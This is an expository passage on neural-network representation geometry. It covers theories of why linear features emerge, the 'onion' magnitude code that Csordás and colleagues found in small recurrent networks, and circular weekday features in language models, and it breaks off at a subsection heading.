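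The model assigns a vector to each context and a vector to each token, and the score for a token is the inner product of the two. The concept "male" is linear if the vector from "queen" to "king" points the same way as the vector from "woman" to "man", and the same holds for every other pair that differs only in this concept.

One of their results concerns contexts that don't determine the concept's value. If the concept is independent of the others and the model has learned the correct odds, then in these contexts the log-odds is the same constant for every pair of tokens. The log-odds is the inner product of the context vector with the pair's difference vector, so any two pairs' difference vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to every such context vector. Independence is a strict condition, though, because most real concepts are correlated.

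Their main result relies instead on gradient descent and on contexts that determine the concept's value. If a context establishes that the ruler is male, "queen" should have a probability of zero. The model can't output exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the odds of "king" over "queen", and the length of the difference vector between them grows without limit. Earlier work on classification had shown that the direction of such a vector converges to the one that separates the training examples with the widest margin.

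Suppose training updates only the token vectors and keeps two context vectors fixed, one for contexts that establish "male" and one for contexts that establish "not male". Every pair of tokens that differs in this concept then gives the same classification problem with the same two examples. All the difference vectors converge to the same widest-margin direction, and the cosine between any two of them approaches 1.

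Jiang and colleagues also proved a version in which the context vectors can change. It requires all the vectors to start perpendicular and equally long, which is roughly true of random vectors in a space with many dimensions. Then the difference between the two context vectors also aligns with the token differences.

The assumptions are strong. The vectors are entries in a lookup table, with no layers to compute them. The theorem uses an exponential loss and covers only contexts that determine a single concept, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a subproblem of next-token prediction. Still, in simulations with three to seven concepts and a full set of contexts, average cosines were between 0.97 and 1.00, and in other tests linearity was robust to leaving some contexts out. The alignment was much weaker in the language model LLaMA-2, although the difference between French and Spanish versions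 of the same sentence aligned better with the French–Spanish direction among tokens than with most unrelated directions.

Lee and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies only to the last layer, because that is where the model takes the inner product with the token vectors. But some of the best evidence for linear features comes from earlier layers. For instance, probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle of the network and less well towards the end.

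Jiang and colleagues concluded that linear structure doesn't depend on the choice of architecture. This is true in the sense that their model has almost no architecture, but its inner product is a linear readout. The modular-division experiment removed this readout but kept gradient descent, and linear structure appeared in only some runs. This result is compatible with their theorem, but it counts against the broader idea that gradient descent produces linear features regardless of how they are read out.

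### How a direction forms during training

Jiang and colleagues' theorem describes a limit in which alignment is perfect, which real networks seldom reach. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) worked out how alignment changes during training and where it ends up.

They considered two yes/no concepts, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). For each colour, a vector runs from the average activation for circles to the average activation for squares. The *abstraction* of shape, α, is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors. If α = 1, shape has the same direction in both colours, which is the definition of linearity that Jiang and colleagues used. If α = −1, the direction reverses when the colour changes, as in an XOR code. The puzzle's country feature is close to α = −1 along its most important axis.

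To see what determines α, let *s* be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, let *c* be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and write the average activation as

*m* + *s*·**p** + *c*·**q** + *sc*·**r**,

where *m* is the overall average. The vector **p** is shape's own component and **r** is the XOR component, which depends on whether the two signs match. Going from circle to square shifts the activation by 2**p** + 2**r** for red objects and by 2**p** − 2**r** for blue ones. Yang and colleagues assume that the components are perpendicular. If ν is the squared length of **r** divided by that of **p**, the cosine is

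α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

ν measures the strength of the XOR component relative to the concept's own component. The two vectors are parallel at ν = 0 and perpendicular at ν = 1, and they approach opposite directions as ν increases further.

The inputs and the training targets each have their own ν, which we can call νx and νy. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues proved that abstraction at the end of training is

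α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy)).

The square root comes from how each component grows. Late in training, the squared strength of a component in the hidden layer grows at a steady rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. Its strength is therefore proportional to the square root of that product, so the ratio of the XOR component's strength to that of the concept's own component is the square root of the ratio of their products.

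If νx = 0.25 and νy = 0.04, the square root of their product is 0.1, so α = 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82. If the product is 0.25, its square root is 0.5, so α = 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33. The table gives other cases and includes the abstraction of the inputs and targets for comparison.

| νx | νy | α of inputs | α of targets | α at end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
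| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.33 |

In this model, the geometry of the trained hidden layer is a compromise between that of the inputs and that of the targets. If either has no XOR component, the hidden layer ends up perfectly linear. Ordinary labels that give shape and colour separately have no XOR component (νy = 0), so the fourth row ends at 1 even though its inputs have one.

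The BlueDot task also has a separate label for each feature. A linear network trained on it should therefore give country the same direction with and without food. Solvers found roughly the opposite in the puzzle model, which fits the other evidence that BlueDot planted the code.

#### Abstraction and readability

A linear probe can still work when α is low. Projecting the average activation onto **p** gives a positive contribution from every square and a negative one from every circle, whatever the colour. A probe trained on both colours can find this direction unless **p** is so small that noise swamps it. Shape becomes completely unreadable to a linear probe only when **p** is zero, which is the pure XOR code.

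Abstraction matters more for a probe that trains in one context and has to work in another. Suppose a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red objects, and the distance between blue squares and blue circles is four times the standard deviation of the noise. By Yang and colleagues' approximate formula for this kind of transfer, the probe misclassifies about 2% of blue objects if α = 1, 5% if α = 0.82 and 25% if α = 0.33. At α = −1 it misclassifies 98% of them, because the rule it learned from red objects is reversed for blue ones.

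#### Depth and initialisation

The deeper a linear network is, the more its targets affect ν in the last hidden layer. With *L* hidden layers, that ν is νx^(1/(*L*+1)) · νy^(*L*/(*L*+1)). For νx = 0.25 and νy = 0.04, going from one hidden layer to four raises α from 0.82 to 0.89. If the two values are swapped, so that the targets have more XOR structure than the inputs, the same change in depth lowers α from 0.82 to 0.70. Depth therefore favours directions only if the targets are more linear than the inputs. Within a single network, abstraction changes steadily across the layers, from its value in the inputs to its value in the last layer.

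The scale of the initial weights affects the path α takes during training but not its final value. From very small weights, each component at first grows exponentially. If the concept's own component is stronger than the XOR component overall (νx·νy < 1), it grows faster and becomes much larger. This brings α close to 1, where it stays for a long time before the XOR component catches up. The smaller the initial weights, the longer this lasts, so a training run of ordinary length might stop while the network looks perfectly linear. With large initial weights, α never rises above its final value.

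Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small convolutional networks trained on images of red and blue cubes and spheres. The networks violate most of the theory's assumptions, but the trends matched the predictions. Abstraction peaked higher with smaller initial weights, ended higher in deeper networks, and was greater in later layers than in earlier ones.

#### Nonlinear functions

The theory also covers very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. If the nonlinear function is erf, an S-shaped curve, the results resemble those of the linear network. The results for ReLU networks depend less on the targets and more on the inputs. With νy = 0, a ReLU network ends with α = 1 only if νx is at most 1. Above that, α falls, reaching zero at νx ≈ 3.5 by the theory's formula and approaching −1 as νx increases further. A ReLU network can therefore have a nearly pure XOR code in its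 hidden layer even when the labels contain no XOR structure.

These values of α describe the hidden layer just before the ReLU. Yang and colleagues also proved that applying erf or ReLU to the layer can only shrink α towards zero. They suggest that many other nonlinear functions have the same effect, and they tested this in pretrained models by switching off only the GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) in the feedforward layer just before the activations they measured.

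In the vision model DINOv3, this raised or preserved the abstraction of shape in all 24 layers. The experiment on the language model Gemma 4 E2B covered 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. Here α was the average cosine between the difference vectors of two word pairs. Switching off GELU in the final layer raised the average from 0.207 to 0.242, and it increased for all 18 directions. The accuracy of linear probes on held-out words rose from 0.944 to 0.953, and was at least as high as before for 17 directions.

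The gain in α is consistent, but the gain in accuracy is tiny. Each probe had 80 test words, so an improvement of 0.009 is less than one extra correct word per translation direction. The one decline, for French to Spanish, is a single word. The test covers only what a nonlinear function does to a finished representation. It didn't measure νx and νy for a language model, so we can't conclude from it whether the law for the end of training holds there. The baseline figures do show that a feature can be readable without being very abstract, since probes were 94% accurate at an average cosine of only about 0.2.

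### Where the tendency weakens

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. These theories suggest that it may not hold where the readout is nonlinear. In a transformer, that includes every layer except the last, because feedforward layers read all the others. Yet linear features are common in the middle layers of language models, so the final readout can't fully explain them. Interference between features and the geometry of the inputs may each be part of the explanation. A shortage of neurons may instead favor nonlinear encodings, as it seems to have done in the recurrent networks that learned the onion code.

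The tendency should also weaken when both the inputs and the targets have strong XOR structure. This can't happen in linear networks when the labels list each concept separately. But next-token prediction has no such labels, and Yang and colleagues note that its νy may be far from negligible.

The Othello model is a suggestive example. The legal moves depend on who owns each stone, and ownership is the XOR of colour and turn. The targets therefore consist almost entirely of the XOR component for colour, so νy is very large for colour and close to zero for ownership. If the law applies to transformers at all, training should store colour in an XOR code and ownership along a direction, which fits the linear probe results.

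But the task hardly ever requires colour on its own, so the encoding doesn't obscure any information necessary for the task. In Yang and colleagues' theory, a linear network would store a concept in a nearly pure XOR code only if the inputs or the targets contained almost none of the concept's own component. If the targets lack that component, an auditor would do better to probe for the XOR instead.

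ReLU networks with XOR-heavy inputs are closer to the puzzle model, because their targets require the concept. Even so, the XOR code in the hidden layer mostly carries over from the inputs, and the ReLU then helps convert it into a form the linear output can read. The probe in the modular-division experiment may have failed for a similar reason, if the head was still doing part of the computation. In the puzzle model, by contrast, a linear probe could read country one layer earlier and again one layer later.

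## How small recurrent networks came to store sequences by magnitude

The onion code is the best-documented case of unaided training producing a code that linear probes cannot decode. Csordás and colleagues found it in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and store whatever they retain of it in a single vector, the hidden state.

### The task and the gates

In the repeat task, the network reads one to nine tokens, chosen at random from 30 symbols, followed by a marker that means "start repeating". It then has to output the same tokens in the same order. During this phase, each token it outputs becomes its next input (autoregressive feedback). The loss depends only on the output tokens, and the only regularization is ordinary weight decay.

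Csordás and colleagues trained networks of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 hidden units, on a million sequences, with five runs per size. The 48-unit networks repeated 95% of new sequences perfectly, the 64-unit networks 97%, and the larger ones nearly all.

The networks are built from gated recurrent units (GRUs). At each step, a GRU computes a candidate vector *u* from the new token and the old hidden state, then blends it into the hidden state *h*:

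new *h* = (1 − *z*) · old *h* + *z* · *u*

The update gate *z* has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the hidden state. An entry takes the candidate's value if its gate is 1, keeps its old value if the gate is 0, and blends the two for values in between. A second gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate.

### Two linear hypotheses

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace of the hidden state. They tested this with interchange interventions, the method Gupta and colleagues used in training, but they swapped subspaces within one vector.

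Suppose one input is "x b y d" and another is "a p c q". If the first and third positions have their own subspaces, copying their contents from the second input's hidden state into the first's should make the network output "a b c d". The subspaces were unknown, so Csordás and colleagues trained a rotation of the hidden state and an assignment of each rotated dimension to at most one position. The network itself stayed frozen and decoded the altered state, so a success shows that it uses the subspaces. The swap worked 100% of the time at 1,024 units and 91% at 512, but only 18% at 256 and almost never below that.

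Their second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. With feedback, the network could take the token it has just output, find the pair that begins with it, and output the other half. But pairs aren't enough if a token occurs twice. In "a b a c", the token after "a" could be "b" or "c". About 74% of random nine-token sequences contain a repeat, so a network that stores pairs must also have another mechanism. The pair intervention succeeded 97% of the time at 256 units and 54% at 128, but only 1% at 64 and 48.

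Csordás and colleagues checked whether the search for subspaces was too weak to work in a small hidden state. They trained 64-unit networks without feedback, and there the pair intervention worked 95% of the time, so the method can find linear codes at this size.

### Gates that close together

The third hypothesis came from looking at the update gates. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates of different entries closed abruptly at different points in the sequence. Each group of entries therefore stopped changing after a particular token, which gave each position its own subspace. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and at the same time.

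Suppose the gate closes gradually, from 0.9 for the first token to 0.3 for the second and 0.1 for the third, and the candidate depends only on the new token. The first token's weight in the final state is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57, the second's is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the third's is 0.1. All three tokens occupy the same entries, at decreasing magnitudes. If the gate stayed at 0.5, the weights would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the last token would have the largest. The network must output the first token first, so the gate has to close quickly enough for that token to keep the largest weight.

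To test whether the network uses magnitude in this way, Csordás and colleagues learned one vector for each of the 30 tokens and a scale for each position. To change the second token from "b" to "c", they subtracted the vector for "b" from the vector for "c", multiplied the difference by the scale for the second position, and added the result to the hidden state. In each entry of the hidden state, the scale for position *j* is

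*s* = *g*γ^*j* + β*j* + *b*,

with four learned parameters. The first term lets the scale shrink by a constant factor at each position.

The table gives the average accuracy of all three interventions.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, token pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
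| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The comparison between the single-token and onion tests isn't quite fair, because the single-token test swaps about half the positions at once, while the onion test changes only one. But the pair test targets one token at a time, like the onion test, and still fails in the small networks. At 64 units, the onion intervention has about 2,200 learned parameters, fewer than the linear search, so greater flexibility doesn't explain its better results.

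As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed both γ and β at 1, which lowered accuracy from 87% to 21%. Taken literally, this control still lets the scale change linearly with position, as *g* + *j* + *b*, and the learned token vectors can give that line any slope. The low score therefore suggests that the scale has to shrink roughly exponentially.

The evidence for an onion code at 48 and 64 units is that the intervention in the bottom row works and both linear interventions fail. The bottom row alone doesn't show which networks use an onion code, because its intervention works nearly as well at 1,024 units, where the linear interventions work perfectly. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the large networks' gates also closing in order, which lets a mixture of different decay rates across entries imitate the sharp closing.

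### Peeling a two-token sequence

Consider three tokens with perpendicular vectors: a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). The code stores the first token at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1, so the sequence "b, c" becomes

1·(0, 1, 0) + 0.1·(0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 0.1).

To decode (0, 1, 0.1), find the largest entry, which is the one for b. Output b and subtract 1·(0, 1, 0), which leaves (0, 0, 0.1). The largest entry is now the one for c, so output c. This also works if a token occurs twice. The sequence "b, b" is stored as (0, 1.1, 0), and subtracting the first b leaves (0, 0.1, 0).

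No weighted sum with a threshold can tell whether the second token is c. Suppose one could, with weights *B* and *C* on the second and third entries and threshold *τ*. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

- "b, c" gives *B* + 0.1*C* > *τ*
- "c, b" gives *C* + 0.1*B* < *τ*
- "c, c" gives 1.1*C* > *τ*
- "b, b" gives 1.1*B* < *τ*

The first two conditions give *B* + 0.1*C* > *C* + 0.1*B*, so *B* is greater than *C*. The last two give 1.1*C* > 1.1*B*, so *C* is greater than *B*, which contradicts the first result.

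The entry for c also shows the problem. It is 0 if c doesn't occur, 0.1 if c is only second, 1 if c is only first and 1.1 if it is both. As the entry increases, the answer to "is c second?" goes from no to yes to no to yes, but a threshold can switch only once. The answer depends on the tenths digit, which a weighted sum can't isolate.

If *B* and *C* stand for the weighted sums of the vectors for b and c, the proof works for any token vectors, perpendicular or not, and any two positive scales where the first is larger. It also covers probes that score each token and choose the highest-scoring one, because the difference between two scores is itself a weighted sum.

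However, the proof assumes that all entries share the same scales. Suppose a network stores the toy code twice, once with scales 1 and 0.1 and once with scales 1 and 0.5. Subtracting the first copy from the second cancels the first token exactly and leaves the second at scale 0.4, where a linear probe can read it. The entries of a real GRU can decay at different rates, so we have to measure whether linear probes fail on its hidden state rather than assume it.

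Csordás and colleagues also built a longer version of the toy, with scales 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. Because each scale is less than half the one before, all the later tokens add up to less than 0.67 in any direction, so the first always dominates. When decoding starts, the scale changes sign and runs through the same sequence again, which subtracts each token as it is fed back. Only the token vectors and the output layer were trained, and all five runs reached perfect accuracy.

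Numerical precision limits how long the sequence can be. If each token's scale is 0.4 times that of the one before, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, while the 16-bit format bfloat16 represents numbers just below 1 in steps of about 0.004. Adding such a small amount to a single entry close to 1 would leave it unchanged. The trained GRUs still worked in this format, and Csordás and colleagues suggest that many redundant entries together provide the missing precision. They don't know how many tokens such a code could hold.

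### One-shot probes and step-by-step removal

Csordás and colleagues then trained several probes to recover the whole sequence from the final hidden state of the 64-unit networks. A linear probe that predicted all positions at once scored 1%, and a small neural network (an MLP) that did the same scored 4%.

The onion probe instead works in steps. A classifier picks the token that dominates the hidden state, then the probe subtracts that token's learned vector at the scale for the current position and runs the same classifier on what remains. This probe scored 97%. A newly trained GRU decoder scored 98% with feedback but only 25% without it.

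These scores appear to count a sequence as correct only if every token is correct, since guessing would get a single token right about 3% of the time. The test set also excludes sequences that occurred in training, and a million training sequences would cover nearly all possible sequences of three tokens or fewer. Almost every test sequence therefore has at least four tokens, so a probe that could decode only the first one or two would still score close to zero.

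The first token is probably linearly readable. The GRU's output layer is linear, so each token must be readable by a weighted sum when the network outputs it. A transformer's unembedding imposes the same constraint on the last activation, and in both cases it applies only to the next output. The network can store later tokens in any form, provided that it can make each one linearly readable in time to output it.

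Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder without feedback can't decode an onion code. This seems slightly too strong, given the 25% score. The onion probe doesn't receive the network's outputs and instead feeds its own predictions back into itself. A sufficiently deep network could presumably carry out the same nine removals internally, but the failed probes had no way to do them one after another.

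### Why feedback matters more than crowding

Csordás and colleagues explain the onion code mainly by the small number of dimensions in the hidden state. If every token in every position had its own direction, the network would have to distinguish 30 × 9 = 270 directions (they give 300) in 64 dimensions. An onion code needs just 30 directions, one per token, at nine scales.

The paper's control suggests the shortage is only part of the reason, however. The networks without feedback had the same task, the same number of units and the same 270 combinations to store, but during the repeat phase they received a blank token at each step instead of their previous output.

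| 64-unit networks | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 97% | 100% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 89% |
| MLP probe | 4% | 95% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |
| Linear intervention, single tokens | 0% | 37% |
| Linear intervention, token pairs | 1% | 95% |
| Onion intervention | 87% | 41% |

Without feedback, the networks learned a mostly linear code in the same 64 dimensions and did slightly better on the task. When feedback was available, gradient descent settled on an onion code, even though a linear code at least as accurate would have fit in those 64 dimensions.

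Feedback makes the onion code usable. To peel off a token, the network must subtract the one it just produced, and the fed-back output identifies that token exactly. Without feedback, the network would have to keep track of its last output internally in order to subtract it. It is less clear why training produces the onion code rather than separate subspaces. The onion code may be easier to find because all the gates can follow one schedule, while separate subspaces require different groups of gates to close at different times. Csordás and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

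The shortage does seem to matter at 48 units. Without feedback, networks of this size had trouble with the task, and a linear probe recovered only 31% of sequences. With feedback, they repeated 95% of sequences correctly.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that a GRU tends to use separate subspaces when it has enough room. In networks with feedback, the single-token intervention goes from mostly failing at 256 units to mostly working at 512. Giving every combination its own dimension would take 270 units, which falls within that range. But 270 isn't a hard limit, because in networks without feedback the same intervention already works 100% of the time at 128 units.

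### How many features fit linearly

Garg and colleagues showed that on the order of *k*² log *m* neurons are enough for *m* features when at most *k* are active at once, which helps explain how 270 directions can fit into 64 dimensions. If any two directions have an inner product below *ε*/*k*, the active features together disturb any one reading by less than *ε*, and random directions meet this condition in a space with that many neurons. The number of neurons needed therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist.

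In the repeat task, *m* is 270 and *k* is 9. Garg and colleagues' lower bound can't determine whether 64 dimensions are too few, because it holds only if the permitted error *ε* exceeds √5·*k*^(3/2)/√*m*, about 3.7 here. The features only range from −1 to 1, so an error of that size would be meaningless. Their upper bound leaves out a constant factor, so it can't settle the question either. The networks without feedback are better evidence for this task. The task is also easier than the one in the theorem, because exactly one token occupies each position and a probe only has to give that token the highest score.

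The network also has enough raw storage. A nine-token sequence contains 9 × log₂ 30 ≈ 44 bits of information. By the counting bound in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 64 units could hold that much even if each had only two distinguishable values. The difficulty is storing the sequence in a form that a simple decoder can read.

Under Garg and colleagues' definitions, the onion code is linearly represented but not linearly accessible. In the toy code, "c in second place" always adds 0.1·c, whatever the first token is, so if we treat each combination of token and position as a feature, the hidden state is a sum of fixed vectors. The onion intervention relies on this linear representation, since it changes a token by adding a vector that doesn't depend on the rest of the sequence.

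The code meets only one of Olah's two conditions, since its features add but don't scale. Making "c in second place" ten times stronger gives "c in first place", when it should give a stronger version of the same feature. His worry about features that don't add therefore applies only in part, because one can still decompose the hidden state into a sum.

A common measure of capacity assigns almost none to the second token, even though peeling recovers that token every time. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* defines the capacity of a feature with direction *w* as |*w*|⁴ divided by the sum of its squared inner products with every feature's direction, including its own. The value is 1 if the feature has a dimension to itself, and the capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions. For the toy code, a position's capacity is the square of its scale divided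 by the sum of the squared scales, which is 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99 for a token in first place and 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.01 for one in second place. The survey cautions that the measure describes only geometry, not what any particular decoder can recover.

### Whether larger models face the same pressure

Csordás and colleagues found the onion code only in their smallest networks, but they argue that it may still matter for language models. A language model handles an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream, so it might also need to compress them. They also suspect that other gated recurrent networks would benefit from onion codes, and that transformers and state-space models could learn them, but they did not test any of these ideas.

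Garg and colleagues' results weaken the argument from the number of features. For a fixed number of active features, squaring the total number only doubles the width a linear code needs. The width grows much faster with the number active at once, and when many are active, an unrestricted decoder would need far fewer neurons. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function, such as a ReLU, to a linear probe hardly increases the number of features it can read. So if a language model has many features active at once, nonlinear decoding could let it use far fewer neurons. But it could do this while still storing every feature along its own direction, without layering features by magnitude.

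Csordás and colleagues also acknowledge that the onion code works for reading a list in order or in reverse, but doesn't allow access to an arbitrary item. A transformer has little need for such a code, because its attention layers can read the activations of each earlier token instead of packing the sequence into one vector. A feature layered by magnitude in the residual stream would also be hard for later layers to use, since they'd first have to remove everything stored at a larger magnitude.

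State-space models, a newer family of sequence models that includes Mamba, are a more likely place to find an onion code. Like GRUs, they carry a fixed-size state forward. The closest evidence comes from *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, in which Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained very small recurrent networks to repeat each input after a fixed delay. Many of their experiments use a hidden state with only two dimensions, so memory is very limited.

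In the linear networks, the hidden state passes through the same matrix at every step, so an input's direction depends on how long ago it arrived. The trained networks rotate and shrink old inputs, which spiral towards zero. A simplified state-space model has linear memory and a ReLU on the output. The ReLU sets negative projections onto the readout direction to zero, so the model can store inputs that aren't due to be output yet in the half of the plane facing away from that direction.

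These networks separate inputs of different ages mainly by angle, although magnitude changes too. The task probably explains much of the difference from the onion code. The inputs are numbers, so their magnitude already carries the value the network has to reproduce. There is also no feedback, and the network has to output an old input while newer and larger ones are still in memory.

When the networks had to remember several kinds of input in two dimensions, they tended to drop some. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the solutions Sharma and colleagues analysed kept five features with no delay, three at a delay of one step, two at two steps and one at three or more. These are selected cases, since only about 8% to 54% of the trained models showed the geometries analysed. Still, they show that a recurrent network short of memory may forget some inputs instead of layering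 them.

Recurrent networks can also use other nonlinear codes when they have to hold several items in memory. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) reports that networks trained to remember sequences of stimuli used a torus-shaped code, which they reshaped to recall each item.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the onion code in a transformer or state-space model, or a dedicated search for it in either. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists it only for GRUs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites Csordás and colleagues for experiments on "reduced-scale LLMs" as well as recurrent networks, but the cited paper contains no experiments on language models.

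*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders trained on Mamba and on Pythia, a family of transformers, using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text. It reports nearly identical geometry for 99.98% of the models' mid-layer representations. This does not rule out onion codes in state-space models, because sparse autoencoders identify directions, and an onion code has directions too. A sparse autoencoder trained on the toy code above could learn the vectors for a, b and c and describe "b, c" as b at strength 1 and c at strength 0.1. Its list of features would look the same as for a model in which b was simply more important than c.

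## Circles and curves in language models

The onion code comes from small networks trained on a toy task. In language models trained on ordinary text, the best-documented features that don't fit on a single line are circles, especially the ring of weekdays that Engels and colleagues first described in 2024. Researchers have since disagreed about what the ring represents and how models use it, and others have worked out why ordinary text would produce one.

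### What makes a feature irreducible

Any two features stored along different directions span a plane, so activations that fill a plane may just reflect two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a test for features that are truly multidimensional.

They let a feature take vectors as values. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of independent parts is a place's latitude and longitude, which can count as two features. If a model gives every breed of dog its own direction, only one is active at a time, so the breeds can count as separate features too. A feature with no such split is irreducible. Points spread around a circle form an irreducible feature, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, however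 the axes are turned.

Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around some line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

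Neither score measures whether a linear probe can read a feature, so finding that a feature is irreducible doesn't tell us whether linear tools would miss it. If all four corners of the XOR square are equally common, its two coordinates are independent. The square is then reducible to two one-dimensional features by this definition, yet no weighted sum of them recovers *a*. The weekday circle is irreducible, but a line separates any one day from the rest. A radius code with every angle equally likely is also irreducible, and a linear probe can't read it.

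### How the circles turned up

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders. These tend to learn many directions around a circle, because with only two, both would have to be active for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Neighbouring directions have a high cosine similarity, so the researchers grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting clouds of points.

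Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2 small, the group for weekdays ranked 9th on the two scores combined, years of the twentieth century 15th, and months 28th. Each showed its values in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable multidimensional features. There may not be many, or the method may miss features with more than two dimensions.

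The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component was an "intensity" direction along which the circle's radius grew, so the whole shape was closer to a cone. On a cone, unlike in the planted radius code of the BlueDot puzzle, a weighted sum can recover the radius from the position along the axis.

### What the interventions showed

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

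They then fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the activation at the weekday token to points on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they put Thursday's point in this plane and replaced everything outside it with the average over all prompts, which removed any other copy of the day that the model could have used. In early layers, the change shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. The change stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt.

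In tests of other positions in the plane, including points well inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the angle. The plane the autoencoder found also worked, though slightly less well than the fitted plane in the same layer.

These interventions show that the plane carries enough information for the model to identify the day, but not how the model adds two days to it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition, unlike small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, which add by rotation. Asked for the month six months after August, Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

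The addition happens around layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues searched for the subspace that holds the result and copied its contents between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly unaided. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never increased the probability of a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers after copying. For some questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied value was still the correct sum, 30, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

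In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of this arithmetic for weekdays, months, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that feedforward layer lowered it only to 86%. The neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic, rather than 7 or 12. A circle for the answer appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25.

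The two sets of results are compatible, because Engels and colleagues intervened earlier in the network and on different models. The weekday circle can supply the day to a later layer that does the sum by another method. But the Llama 3.1 8B results weaken the claim by Engels and colleagues that the circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks, at least for that model. They also show that a probe can fail because it is applied too early. In layer 18, the model hasn't finished computing the month.

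### A ring or seven points

A circle through the points for the seven days of the week also includes points between them, which might represent times within a day. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B. The phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation along this curve in small steps, the model's answer shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line from one day to another, it passed through the middle of the ring, and probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.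 Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's output distributions, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances.

In *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim argued that the points between the days don't represent anything. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, but ran their tests of clock time, uncertainty and natural text on Llama. (This is a different Gupta from the one behind INTERPBENCH.)

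#### Time of day

If the ring represented time continuously, 360° would cover seven days, or about 2° per hour. If noon were at the average position for its day, midnight would be about 26° away. Gupta and colleagues tested sentences that gave a clock time followed by a day. The time never moved the activation by more than 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. The shifts went in the expected direction, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

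The model does represent clock time, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane, and the main axis for clock time was at 88° to that plane.

A steering experiment tested whether the small shifts on the ring matter. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the ring, by up to half the distance to the next or previous day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same length along the difference between "late" and "early" activations, with its component along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the variable that seemed to lie along the ring behaves more like a separate, ordinary direction.

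#### Uncertainty and natural text

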